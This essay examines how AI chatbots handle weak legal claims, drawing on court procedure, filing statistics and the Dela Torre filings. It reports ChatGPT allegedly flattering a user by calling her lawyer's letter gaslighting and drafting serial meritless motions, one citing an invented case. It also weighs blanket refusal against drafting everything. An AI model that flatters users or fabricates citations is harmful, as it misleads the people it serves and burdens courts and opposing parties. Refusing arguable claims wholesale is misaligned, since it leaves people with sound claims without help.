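# How AI Systems Can Respond to Weak Legal Claims Without Refusing or Drafting Everything

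## How courts deal with weak claims, and what AI has changed

Federal law has allowed people in the United States to bring a civil lawsuit without a lawyer since 1789. Courts call them self-represented, or "pro se", litigants. Since late 2022 they have been able to use chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can within minutes turn a grievance into a document that looks like a lawyer's work. Some of the resulting claims are good, some are weak, meaning they will probably fail, and some abuse the court or the person sued.

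The companies that run chatbots must decide how their systems respond when someone asks for help with a weak claim. A system can refuse, or it can draft whatever the person asks for without comment. It can also take a middle course, such as giving a candid opinion of the claim's chances, warning about penalties and costs, adding a step that slows the person down, or sending them to a court's self-help service. But courts had ways of dealing with weak claims long before chatbots existed, and only a court can make a binding decision on whether a claim has merit. How much a chatbot needs to do depends on how well the courts' methods work and on who pays while the courts apply them.

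### From complaint to trial

A federal civil case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint explaining why the court has power to hear the dispute, what happened, which law the defendant broke and what the plaintiff wants. Filing costs $405, about double the median fee in state courts according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). The clerk who accepts the complaint does not judge the claim's merits.

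A plaintiff who cannot afford the fee can ask the court to waive it, by declaring their finances under penalty of perjury. The waiver comes with an early check. Under 28 U.S.C. 1915(e)(2), a judge must dismiss a fee-waiver case on finding any of the following:

- the declaration of poverty is untrue;
- the claim is frivolous (roughly, it has no arguable basis) or malicious;
- the complaint does not state a claim on which a court could grant relief;
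- the plaintiff wants money from someone who is legally immune.

The judge can do this at any time, and usually does it before the defendant receives the papers. A weak claim that stops here costs the defendant nothing, though the public pays for the judge's time.

A plaintiff who pays the fee mostly skips that check. A judge can dismiss the case without being asked, for instance when the court plainly has no jurisdiction, but in ordinary civil cases no statute requires a judge to review the complaint for merit before the defendant receives it. The plaintiff normally has 90 days to serve the defendant with the complaint and a summons, and most defendants then have 21 days to respond. Once served, the defendant is usually paying a lawyer.

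A defendant usually responds to a weak claim by first filing a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and considers whether they plausibly show a violation of the law. When plaintiffs represent themselves, judges must read their complaints generously and often overlook technical faults. Even so, a complaint will fail if the plaintiff alleges only that "my employer discriminated against me because of my age." It will probably survive if the plaintiff alleges that the manager promoted a named younger colleague and gave age as the reason, even if the manager never said that.

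A motion to dismiss can end a claim that is wrong in law or thin on facts, but not one that is well told but untrue. To defeat such a claim, the defendant usually has to wait for summary judgment, which tends to come after months of discovery, when each side demands documents from the other and questions witnesses under oath. The judge then looks at the evidence and rules for one side without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other. The remaining cases settle or go to trial.

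In the United States, each side generally pays its own lawyer, win or lose. A plaintiff without a lawyer may risk little more than the $405 federal filing fee and some evenings of work, while the defendant's legal bill grows at every stage and is mostly unrecoverable. Rule 11 of the federal procedural rules lets judges penalise improper filings. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), lawyers for mortgage companies describe a wave of self-represented suits full of fabricated citations and debunked arguments. Such suits also take up court time, which is hard to replace because only Congress can add federal judgeships.

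### Why people sue without a lawyer

People charged with a crime in the United States have a right to a lawyer, but people with a civil dispute do not. *GenAI revolutionizing court filings*, from the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state courts, gives the example of a homeowner who paid a contractor $25,000 to remodel a bathroom and never got the work done. A lawyer may cost too much for a claim of that size, so the homeowner has to drop it or file without one.

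Some people also file without a lawyer because they can't find one willing to take the case. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, who wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. Zhong approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, and none took the case. Some did not want to fight institutions with far greater resources, and others worried about receiving threats. Zhong and his son drafted the complaints with AI, and later partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. Their experience suggests that failing to find a lawyer is a poor test of whether a claim is weak, though it is sometimes a sign of weakness.

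### What the court records show

Shah and Levy, doctoral students at MIT and the University of Southern California, examined records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal 2005 onward, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation. Self-represented cases made up about 11% of filings for almost two decades. Their share rose from 11.4% in fiscal 2023 to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of self-represented cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025.

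Nearly all of the growth came from people who sued. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases with a self-represented defendant fell slightly. Cases with lawyers on both sides held steady, so most of the extra suits look like new ones. However, some people could have stopped using lawyers while new represented cases made up the difference.

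Shah and Levy explain the pattern with a small economic model. A person hires a lawyer when the lawyer's value to them, V, is above the price, p. A chatbot makes it easier to do the work alone, which lowers V by a. People for whom a lawyer was only just worth paying for, with V between p and p + a, now represent themselves. There should be more of them in types of case where many people already went without a lawyer, so Shah and Levy split 86 case types by their self-represented share before AI. The share rose sharply in the half that includes civil rights (51% before AI) and foreclosure (31%), but barely changed in the half that includes patents (3%) and product liability (4%).

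The number of filings and orders in each case also rose. Courts log every motion, response and order as a docket entry, and Shah and Levy matched 46 million of these to their cases. Self-represented cases used to average 16.9 entries in their first 180 days, and by the second quarter of 2025 they averaged 23.3. Represented cases went from 18.2 to 22.5, so lawyers are writing more as well. With more cases and more entries in each, the average court was handling 158% more entries from new self-represented cases than before AI. Cases did not take noticeably longer to finish.

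Shah and Levy looked for direct evidence of AI writing by running a commercial detector, Pangram, on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The last figure is 36 of 200 complaints, with a margin of error of about five points either way. The sample probably understates AI use among people without lawyers, because it mixes their complaints with lawyers' and comes from a public archive that mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers fill.

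Another study, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), examines what happens to AI-written complaints. It draws on about 2.8 million federal filings and the text of 12,842 self-represented complaints, all from civil rights and a broad group of other statutory cases. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features that tend to mark AI prose, rather than using a commercial detector: even sentence lengths, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also score high, so the increase in the flagged share is more useful than the share itself. Among complaints written without a court form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points.

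The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.01 legal citations per thousand words compared with 4.40 in the rest, but they did worse in court. Among closed cases, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases also ended more often before the defendant had answered the complaint (47.8% compared with 39.0%). Outright wins were too rare to compare.

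Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations but cannot separate them. Chatbots easily produce fluent prose with citations, but a judge deciding a motion to dismiss needs specific facts. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker cases. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, so a person with a poor claim may become more confident in it.

The gap does not measure the effect of using a chatbot on a given claim. It is a raw difference between 406 flagged cases and 1,911 others, not adjusted for the kind of plaintiff or claim. Some flagged complaints were not written by AI, and AI surely helped with some of the unflagged ones. Many recent cases are also still open, and early dismissals are over-represented among those that have closed.

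Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented litigants with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after. Over the same period, the number of cases filed by self-represented plaintiffs rose from 4,152 a quarter to 6,423. If the waiver shares apply to those counts, fee-waiver cases grew by about 31% and fee-paying cases by about 72%. Most of the growth would then be in fee-paying cases, which skip the early check under section 1915(e), so the defendant is likely to have to pay a lawyer before a judge looks at the claim.

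### State courts, and the trouble with detectors

State courts handle most American civil cases. In November 2026, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI and its RegLab published the first systematic measurement of AI drafting in these courts, covering four of them. In two California counties, Santa Clara and San Francisco, more than a third of 2026 civil suits other than debt collection show signs of AI drafting, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). The rise was steepest among self-represented plaintiffs. In Santa Clara, the share of their complaints with signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). About a third of the complaints that lawyers filed there also showed signs of AI.

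Such numbers can be fragile. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that changing the settings on a single detector could make it flag anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of boilerplate, which makes it hard for a detector to tell AI text from human text. The researchers instead started with nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found fake citations, since these had almost certainly involved AI. They then estimated how many new complaints resemble those filings more than they resemble complaints from before ChatGPT. They call the result conservative, which seems right, since AI text that a careful person has checked and rewritten should look less like the filings with fake citations.

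Detectors have the same trouble with other specialised writing. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI text in mathematics, tested Pangram 4, a recent version of the detector family that Shah and Levy used. When given extracted text, Pangram 4 caught only 32.4% of proofs written by leading AI models. This suggests that a detector can perform well on everyday prose and still miss most of the AI text in a technical field, though results on proofs do not carry over directly to complaints.

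### Is AI the cause?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers the sharpest criticism of Shah and Levy. It argues that their paper attributes to AI a rise that economic and political events could explain, that AI detectors are unreliable, and that calling self-represented people a "burden" blames them for using the one resource they can afford.

On detectors, the reply is half right. It cites research in which detectors wrongly flagged non-native English speakers, and other work in which paraphrasing cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%. It also objects that the benchmark behind Pangram did not include legal text. Shah and Levy did test for false alarms on legal text, though, and found one in 800. That test leaned towards lawyers' writing, so it says little about self-represented people who write English as a second language. Missed AI text is probably the larger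 error, and it would make the true figure higher than 18%. (The reply also treats all 1,600 complaints as self-represented, which they were not.)

Federal records do not fit well with the argument that economic hardship increased self-representation. According to that argument, household debt and missed payments were climbing from 2021, and people who fall behind on debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. Those people would be defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Hardship could still lead people to sue, for example over a foreclosure or a lost job, and Georgetown Law points out that self-representation also grew after the 2008 financial crisis, before AI chatbots were available.

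The political argument is stronger, but its timing fits only part of the rise. In 2025 the Trump administration cut back federal enforcement of consumer protection and civil rights law, which left more people to bring such cases themselves, and filings had their largest single-year jump. But self-represented filings had already reached 31,478 in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024, about 8,000 above the old average.

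Cohen-Sasson's trend estimates give limited evidence that AI has increased self-representation. Before ChatGPT, the self-represented share was almost flat, growing by 0.08 percentage points a year. Afterwards it grew by 3 points a year, without a sudden jump, which is roughly what we would expect from a tool that spreads gradually. But the share had begun to rise before ChatGPT was released. It was 13.1% in the last four quarters before the release, above the long-run average of 11.3%.

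Shah and Levy say that they have not identified a causal effect, although they call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody has yet been able to say whether AI is producing suits that would otherwise never have reached a court. The evidence that people use AI to write complaints is now very good. AI likely accounts for a substantial part of the rise in filings, given the timing and the kinds of case involved, but nobody can say exactly how much.

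### More filings and more abuse

Suppose AI did cause most of the rise. It still would not follow that abuse has grown at the same pace, or at all.

The clearest counterexample is in Vermont, where self-represented filings in the federal court rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Shah and Levy traced nearly all of the increase to immigrants who had waited, sometimes for two years or more, for the government to decide their applications and were asking a judge to order a decision. Online groups had shared instructions for drafting the papers with AI and filing them in Vermont, a small court with a fast docket. The immigrants chose the court strategically, but each had a real complaint about a delayed application.

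National outcomes have changed little, which also does not suggest a large increase in weak claims. Among self-represented cases that closed within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% after, while settlements went from roughly 20% to 23%. This is compatible with Cohen-Sasson's finding that flagged complaints fare worse. Flagged complaints are about a sixth of the closed cases in that comparison, so a gap of 7.5 points would move the overall dismissal rate by little more than one point. Claims could still have become weaker if better drafting is making up for it. Courts also have much more work because the number of cases has doubled. Dismissals rose from about 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500, and settlements from about 390 to more than 900.

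The flagged complaints do not seem to come mainly from a few habitual litigants using chatbots to sue more often. Cohen-Sasson found that 79.4% of them came from plaintiffs appearing in the sample for the first time, compared with 70.2% of the other complaints. Shah and Levy ran a rough check by surname and found that existing litigants were filing somewhat more, but the increase was small compared with the number of new litigants. That check is preliminary, and they have not yet published the details.

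Dismissal is a poor measure of abuse because courts dismiss good claims too. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer in Ohio, told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the whole case. Tyminski thought a lawyer would have recovered something for her. Dismissal statistics don't distinguish her case from one that nobody should have brought. A better measure of abuse would be, for example, how often judges find a claim frivolous, impose a penalty or restrict a person's future filings. Neither Shah and Levy nor Cohen-Sasson measured these.

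## Weak, frivolous and vexatious claims told apart

Most claims that fail are neither frivolous nor vexatious. "Weak" is an everyday word for any claim that will probably lose. "Frivolous" is a legal label for a much smaller group of claims with no arguable basis. "Vexatious" mostly describes a person whom a court has found to file abusively and repeatedly. A chatbot that confuses these terms may discourage people who have a fair point to argue, or help people whom a judge has already told to stop.

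### What makes a claim frivolous

The leading definition of a frivolous claim comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Neitzke v. Williams* (1989). Harry Williams, an Indiana prisoner with a brain tumour that affected his balance, sued five prison officials under a fee waiver. He alleged that prison doctors had refused to treat the tumour, and that officials had moved him to a worse cell house without a hearing when he stopped working. The trial judge found that neither allegation stated a claim the law recognises and dismissed both as frivolous.

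The Supreme Court held unanimously that the judge had confused two tests. A complaint fails to state a claim whenever the law offers no remedy on the facts alleged, even if the legal question was close. It is frivolous only if it "lacks an arguable basis either in law or in fact." The claim about the cell house was frivolous because prisoners plainly have no right to stay in a particular cell house. The medical claim was not frivolous, at least against two of the officials, because Williams might still have had a rational argument even though he had not alleged the "deliberate indifference" that the Constitution requires. The justices noted that they had recently voted 9–0 to revive a lawsuit that lower courts had dismissed for failing to state a claim.

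In *Denton v. Hernandez* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges in fee-waiver cases may reject alleged facts that are "clearly baseless" instead of assuming, as usual, that they are true. The Court's other terms for such facts included "fanciful", "delusional" and "wholly incredible". Allegations that are merely unlikely do not meet the test. The plaintiff in *Denton*, a California prisoner, had filed five suits alleging that inmates and officials at several prisons had drugged and raped him, 28 times in all. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later applied the test to a prisoner's claim that computer monitoring was harming him with laser rays. A person whose suit is dismissed on this ground can still pay the fee and make the same allegations again.

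The definition of "frivolous" is not entirely settled. One appeals court let judges consider a suit's small value when deciding whether it is frivolous, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief in *Nagy v. Butner*. That brings "frivolous" closer to "trivial", which would disadvantage people with sound claims to small sums.

Congress has since told judges to also dismiss fee-waiver cases that fail to state a claim, so Williams's medical claim might not get past the first check today. Whether a claim is frivolous still matters, because a civil rights plaintiff who loses generally has to pay the defendant's lawyers only if the claim was frivolous. A finding of frivolousness can also help justify restricting what a person files in future.

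In *Neitzke*, the Court also assumed that the cost of suing and the fear of penalties would keep most people who pay the filing fee from bringing inarguable claims. Cost probably deters fewer such claims now than it did in 1989, because a chatbot removes much of the work of drafting, though not the fee.

A complaint can be much worse than the claim behind it. In October 2025 a federal judge in Arizona granted a man a fee waiver but ordered him to write any new complaint himself, without AI. His first one, apparently written by ChatGPT, cited statutes and other legal authority but alleged no facts, according to Mealey's, in *Judge: Pro Se Plaintiff May Not Use AI In Drafting Amended Complaint* (2025), so it didn't show whether he had a good case. It is also a mistake to take good prose for a good claim. Mohamed and Curran (2026), defence lawyers with no obvious reason to be generous to rough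 filings, advise businesses in *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure* not to assume that a short, rough filing is frivolous or that a long, sophisticated one has merit.

### What makes a litigant vexatious

A court that finds someone vexatious usually imposes a prefiling order, which requires the person to get permission before filing anything new. The test in the western states comes from the Ninth Circuit's *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990). A trial judge had forbidden Steven De Long, who was suing under a fee waiver, to file any more papers without permission. The appeals court sent the order back, partly because the judge had given De Long no warning and no chance to object. Before restricting a litigant, a federal judge there must:

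- give the person notice and an opportunity to oppose the order;
- list the cases and motions that make it necessary;
- find that the filings are frivolous or harassing;
- limit the order to the particular abuse.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and its neighbours, has a similar test.

In August 2026 Judge Sharon Gleason proposed a prefiling order against a woman in Alaska who had brought 71 cases in a year, according to Alaska News' *Federal judge moves to restrict filings by plaintiff who brought 71 lawsuits* (2026). Under the order, the court would review each new document from her before accepting it. More than 45 of the cases named the US Air Force, which is generally immune from suit. Others named state agencies and judges, who were also immune, and some concerned events in 2015 that were probably too old to sue over. When the court dismissed her cases, she filed more than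 60 motions to reopen them. Nothing in the article suggests that she used AI.

Restrictions can be much narrower. In July 2026, a federal judge in California declared a man a vexatious litigant for filing serial lawsuits under a state privacy law, but required him to get permission only for new digital-privacy claims in that district. He has appealed, according to Mohamed and Curran.

California's own statute, section 391 of its Code of Civil Procedure, is more mechanical. One of its tests covers anyone who has lost at least five cases in seven years without a lawyer, not counting small claims. Other tests cover people who keep reopening decided cases or who repeatedly file meritless motions. A person could meet the five-loss test by losing five arguable cases. The Ninth Circuit (2012) set aside a federal judge's order that relied on that test, because federal law also requires explicit findings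 that the filings were frivolous or harassing.

Courts in England and Wales decide whether to restrict litigants by counting their hopeless filings. A judge who rejects a claim or application that was bound to fail records it as "totally without merit". After two such applications, a court can make a limited civil restraint order, which stops the person from making more applications in that case without permission. Someone who persists, in practice at least three times, can receive an extended order covering anything connected with the dispute. If an extended order would not be enough, a general order can cover all claims in the courts it names. This seems a better test than counting losses, because a person can lose any number of arguable cases without coming closer to a restriction, and each warning is on record before a court makes an order.

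### Strength and conduct

The strength of a claim is separate from how a person conducts the case, and people pursue both strong and weak claims properly or abusively. The homeowner whose contractor never remodelled the bathroom may well have a strong claim, and she files properly if she sues once and sticks to the facts. A tenant who sues once over an untested reading of a lease, loses and accepts the result has a weak claim but has not abused anyone. The Alaska plaintiff combined hopeless claims with abusive conduct.

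A simple screen for merit would miss the remaining combination, a strong claim pursued abusively. Jarek Molski, the wheelchair user in *Molski v. Evergreen Dynasty* (Ninth Circuit, 2007), had brought hundreds of disability-access suits against California businesses. He demanded at least $4,000 a day from one restaurant until it became fully accessible. The trial judge accepted that many of the businesses were probably breaking the law. But Molski had claimed a string of nearly identical injuries, 13 of them within five days. The appeals court upheld an order requiring him to get permission before filing new access suits, reasoning that a person with a partly legitimate claim can still litigate frivolously by inventing or grossly exaggerating facts.

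A court can end a case over bad conduct without deciding whether the claim was good. In December 2025 an Ohio federal judge declared a disability benefits claimant vexatious, fined him $1,500 and restricted his filings. The judge cited his failures to appear and his use of citations fabricated by AI, according to Mealey's, in *Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant* (2025). The dismissal was "without prejudice", which left open whether he was entitled to the benefits. Mach (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant's appeal after he blames AI* that the court threw out the man's appeal in August 2026 as "fundamentally tainted by the appellant's conduct", after he had blamed AI for misleading filings.

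A litigant's conduct outside court filings can be vexatious. An Ontario judge found a personal injury plaintiff's behaviour vexatious and ordered him to stop emailing the defence lawyers and court staff (Carolino, 2026, *Superior Court orders personal injury plaintiff to stop emailing defence counsel*).

### Restrictions on people who filed with AI

On November 18, 2026, Florida's Fourth District appeals court barred Willie Joe Jones from filing in his case without a lawyer. Jones, a disbarred attorney with a fraud conviction, had filed more than 70 documents in a trial court since April 2025, many of them AI-generated, according to *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026). The clerk must now reject anything from him unless a Florida lawyer in good standing has signed it.

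The same court had imposed a similar ban in May on a litigant, Avery, whose AI-written filings contained misleading arguments and false citations, as Perez (2026) reports in *Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI*. Avery also had to find a lawyer for pending cases or risk losing them, according to RumbergerKirk's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*. In April, Canada's Federal Court barred a man from starting or continuing proceedings without permission. The reasons included repeated complaints and court actions as well as AI-tainted filings, according to Khan (2026) in *Federal Court bars vexatious litigant over numerous proceedings, AI submissions*.

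None of these bans resulted from AI use alone. Another Florida opinion, *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), describes the Avery ban as "due in part to" AI fabrications. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court decisions on fabricated AI material, told Bloomberg Government that many of the self-represented people in such cases are also vexatious litigants (*Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*). His database covers people whom judges caught, so it provides little information about the many who use a chatbot without incident.

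The Florida bans are harsher in one way than the order proposed in Alaska, where a judge would review each new filing and could allow a good one. In Florida, the clerk checks for a lawyer's signature, so a person whom no lawyer will represent cannot be heard, however good the next filing is. Nan Zhong's search for a lawyer suggests that this could happen to someone with an arguable claim.

Judges can also warn litigants without restricting their filings. On October 7, 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal did this in a case where a self-represented man had relied on AI, warning litigants that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI submissions. *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that Griffin had seen court papers grow longer, less comprehensible and more aggressive, and suspected AI was partly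 responsible. If she is right, a chatbot can make a person's conduct worse without changing the strength of the claim.

### Five hard cases

A chatbot usually has the user's account and any documents the user has supplied. A judge has the docket, the official record of what has happened in a case, and can look up the person's other cases. This difference matters most for claims near the boundaries between weak, frivolous and vexatious.

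If a surgeon injured a patient four years ago and the deadline for suing was two years, the patient's claim is weak. But in many states the two years start only when the patient discovers the injury, or should have discovered it, so the claim could still be in time if a scan first revealed the damage six months ago. Defendants also normally have to raise the deadline themselves, and can lose the defence if they don't. The claim is frivolous only if no exception is even arguable. A chatbot can ask about the dates and the reason for the delay. The docket shows whether the patient has sued before and whether the defendant has relied on the deadline.

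A settlement allegedly obtained by fraud is harder to assess from one side's account. Suppose an employee gave up all claims against a company, then discovered that it had lied during the negotiations. The agreement defeats a new suit unless a court sets it aside, which it may do for fraud. Federal rules require the employee to state who said what, when, and why it was false. Regret about a low payment is not fraud. If the user shares the agreement, a chatbot can compare it with the story and ask whether the employee knew the truth before signing, but it cannot get the company's version. Court records may show that a judge approved the settlement or has already rejected the same accusation.

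Some plaintiffs bring claims that lose under current precedent and argue that the precedent should change. A trial judge has to follow the precedent, so the plaintiff should expect to lose at first and hope to win on appeal. Rule 11 allows serious arguments for changing the law, and under *Neitzke*, close legal questions are arguable even when the plaintiff turns out to be wrong. But courts have rejected the argument that wages are not taxable income so often that they now treat it as frivolous. A chatbot can identify the precedent and explain that only a higher court can change it. It may need court records to find out whether an appeal on the same question is pending, or whether this user has already tried the argument and lost.

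A grievance can be true and still have no legal remedy. Williams may have been moved to another cell without a hearing, but his claim was frivolous because no law gave him a right to one. A person whom a judge treated unfairly usually cannot sue that judge for damages, though an appeal may be possible. A chatbot has most of what it needs to assess these claims because the answer depends on the law, not on disputed facts. The docket gives the date of the ruling, which determines whether there is still time to appeal.

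An AI system can learn the least about a claim from the conversation when it is the user's tenth filing on a matter that a court has already decided. In *Bernardini v. Obama* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California noted that a complaint that merely repeats earlier claims can be frivolous for that reason alone. In 2026, the Florida Supreme Court sanctioned a man in *Arce v. Chief Judge Timothy D. Osterhaus* over numerous filings about his family-law cases, after a lower court had twice barred him. But a tenth filing is sometimes justified, for example when a parent's circumstances have changed and a custody order no longer fits them.

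Each filing in a series may look reasonable when read alone. In *Denton*, the magistrate who first reviewed the five complaints thought none was necessarily frivolous by itself. He changed his view after reading them together, because they alleged the same method of attack at every prison. A chatbot asked to write the fifth complaint would probably see only that one. Access to court records would help, but a search by name could miss some cases. The Alaska plaintiff filed 63 of hers under a hyphenated version of her surname.

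Motive can be easier to see in a conversation than in court. A man may tell a chatbot that he wants to keep filing until his former wife runs out of money for lawyers, but he is unlikely to put that in the complaint.

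## Refusing and drafting everything

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a motion to reopen a lawsuit they settled a year ago. Courts rarely grant such motions. The chatbot could refuse, or it could write the whole motion without comment, and there are at least six responses in between. The table is ordered roughly from the least help with the filing to the most.

| Response | What the chatbot does | Example |
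|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to help | Will not help reopen a settled case |
| General information | Explains the law without applying it to the person's facts | Explains when judges can reopen a closed case |
| Merit assessment | Gives a reasoned opinion on this claim's chances | Explains that the motion will probably fail, because regret is not a ground for reopening |
| Warning | Tells the person what filing could cost them | Mentions that judges can fine people for improper filings |
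| Friction | Adds a step before the person can go on | Asks to see the signed agreement before writing anything |
| Referral | Directs the person to human help | Gives contact details for the court's self-help service |
| Partial drafting | Writes only some of the document | Writes a dated account of the signing, but no legal argument |
| Full drafting | Writes a document ready to file, with no comment on its merit | Writes the complete motion |

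If a chatbot gives a frank opinion of the claim and then writes the complete motion, that is still an intermediate response, because the person has heard the odds. If it refuses but explains why, its response is close to a merit assessment. Refusing without giving reasons leaves the person with nothing to act on.

### The Dela Torre filings

In March 2026, an insurer sued OpenAI over the legal help that ChatGPT had given a former claimant. The complaint by Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) describes that help in unusual detail. Everything below is Nippon's allegation, except for the court rulings.

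Graciela Dela Torre sued Nippon in December 2022, after it stopped paying her disability benefits. They settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up every claim connected with her policy, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", which meant she could not bring it again.

A year later Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer that the settlement might rest on errors and missing documents, and that she wanted to reopen the case. On January 7, 2025, he replied, rejecting her account of the errors, reminding her that she had signed a release and telling her that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. After ChatGPT answered that he was, and that the letter dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility, she fired her lawyers.

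She then told ChatGPT about the settlement and asked how to undo it. ChatGPT drafted a motion under Rule 60(b), which lets a federal judge reopen a closed case on a few narrow grounds. The draft argued that her former lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that the agreement reached her late and contained terms she had not known about. She filed the motion on or about January 22.

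After that she filed 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the same closed case. The subpoena gave Nippon five days to hand over surveillance records, including its communications with lawyers. In one of the motions, she asked to question a senior executive under oath. On February 13 the judge denied the motion to reopen, finding that Dela Torre's "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

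The day before that ruling, she had started a second suit against two other companies. On March 10 she added Nippon to it. Over the following year, by Nippon's counts, she filed 44 motions, memorandums, demands and similar papers in the second suit, and 14 requests for the judge to accept certain facts without proof, with one filing included in both counts. At least one of these papers cited a case that does not exist. Nippon puts its costs at about $300,000.

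Nippon claims that ChatGPT drafted all of this, but it is partly inferring that from the tone, formatting and small scales-of-justice icons in the filings. However, Dela Torre did describe ChatGPT in a court paper as a tool designed to help people without a lawyer, like her.

### Where a different response was possible

The first opportunity came when Dela Torre asked ChatGPT about her lawyer's manner in his letter. ChatGPT apparently answered that question, but she needed to know whether he was right about the law. He mostly was. Rule 60(b) allows exceptions, so "could not be reopened" was a little too strong, but the exceptions are narrow. A chatbot could have explained this and suggested that she get a second opinion from another lawyer before firing her lawyers.

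The next opportunity came when she asked for the motion. The rule's text shows that the arguments fit it badly. Its misconduct provision covers misconduct by an opposing party, but the draft accused her own lawyers. Its provision on new evidence covers things she could not reasonably have found earlier, which is hard to argue about the terms of an agreement she had signed. If her lawyers made her sign a blank page, her grievance was mainly against them, and she could have considered a malpractice claim or a complaint to the body that licenses lawyers.

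However, if a chatbot had made her wait a week, she would have lost the chance to file on time. Motions on these two grounds must reach the court within a year of the order they challenge. The court had dismissed her case on January 24, 2024, so on January 22, 2025 she had two days left. The best response was probably to tell her plainly that the motion was likely to fail, mention the deadline, and draft the motion if she still wanted to file.

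The subpoena and most of the later motions were different. She had no right to demand documents in a closed case, and nothing she demanded would have helped her unless the judge first agreed to reopen it. A chatbot could have declined to draft the subpoena and those motions until the judge ruled, and she would have lost almost nothing.

A judge upheld the settlement on February 13. The usual way to challenge that ruling was an appeal, and she still had time left in the 30-day window when she added Nippon to the second suit instead. A chatbot that asked what had happened in the first case would have learned about the ruling. ChatGPT might have had to ask because it may not have had access to the earlier exchanges. It is unclear from Nippon's complaint whether she used one long conversation or many.

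So the case for helping her weakened as the filings went on. A chatbot that responded to every filing the same way would have got some of them wrong.

### The case for refusing

Refusal would mainly protect the other side. Nippon says it spent about $300,000 on this dispute after it had already paid to end it. Defence lawyers describe the same problem on a smaller scale. Kristin White, who defends employers, told Bloomberg Government that cases against self-represented plaintiffs can cost 10% to 15% more than a typical employment claim, because the plaintiffs demand larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over documents. Minh Vu, who defends disability-access claims, said some opponents answered her team's filings within an hour. Both lawyers have an interest in the matter and are generalising from a handful of cases, but their accounts fit the growth in docket entries that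 Shah and Levy found.

Judges sometimes order a plaintiff to pay the defendant's legal fees, but the award may not cover them in full. In December 2025 a federal judge in California ordered a man who had been suing over single-character web addresses to pay more than $66,000 towards his opponents' legal fees. Their lawyers had asked for more than $210,000. He appealed with a 456-page brief made up mostly of motions he had already filed in the lower court, including at least two that the judge had criticised for citing invented cases.

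Refusal could also protect the person asking. By March 2026, at least 24 self-represented people in the United States had received financial penalties in cases involving AI, over half of them since December 2025. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026), an article on the Nippon case, mentions a $10,000 penalty from a Missouri appeals court for a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases. Dela Torre has not been fined, according to Nippon, but she lost her lawyers.

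Eran Kahana, a technology lawyer whom Pierga quotes, argues that the line between legal information and legal practice depends on what a system "is built to do and what it is built to refuse", and that OpenAI built one with no "refusal architecture". A chatbot built to refuse legal practice would give only general information. It would not have drafted Dela Torre's motion or judged her lawyer's letter. But it also could not have told her that her arguments did not fit the rule, which might have helped her most, because that is legal advice about her case.

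Refusing only the weak claims would avoid this problem if chatbots could identify them reliably, but a chatbot hears only one side. Even a fairly accurate one would turn away many people with good claims. Suppose, for illustration, that 600 of every 1,000 requests concern claims that would fail, and that the chatbot judges 80% of the good claims and 80% of the bad ones correctly. It would refuse 480 people with bad claims and 80 with good ones, so one refusal in seven would be a mistake. Someone a chatbot turns away may also get no reasons and no chance to appeal, unlike a plaintiff whose case a judge dismisses.

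A bad filing can also contain a good claim. In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to punish a self-represented man whom it suspected of citing AI-invented cases. The court sent his case back to the lower court, according to Pierga. A chatbot that screened for the quality of the paperwork might have stopped him from pursuing his case.

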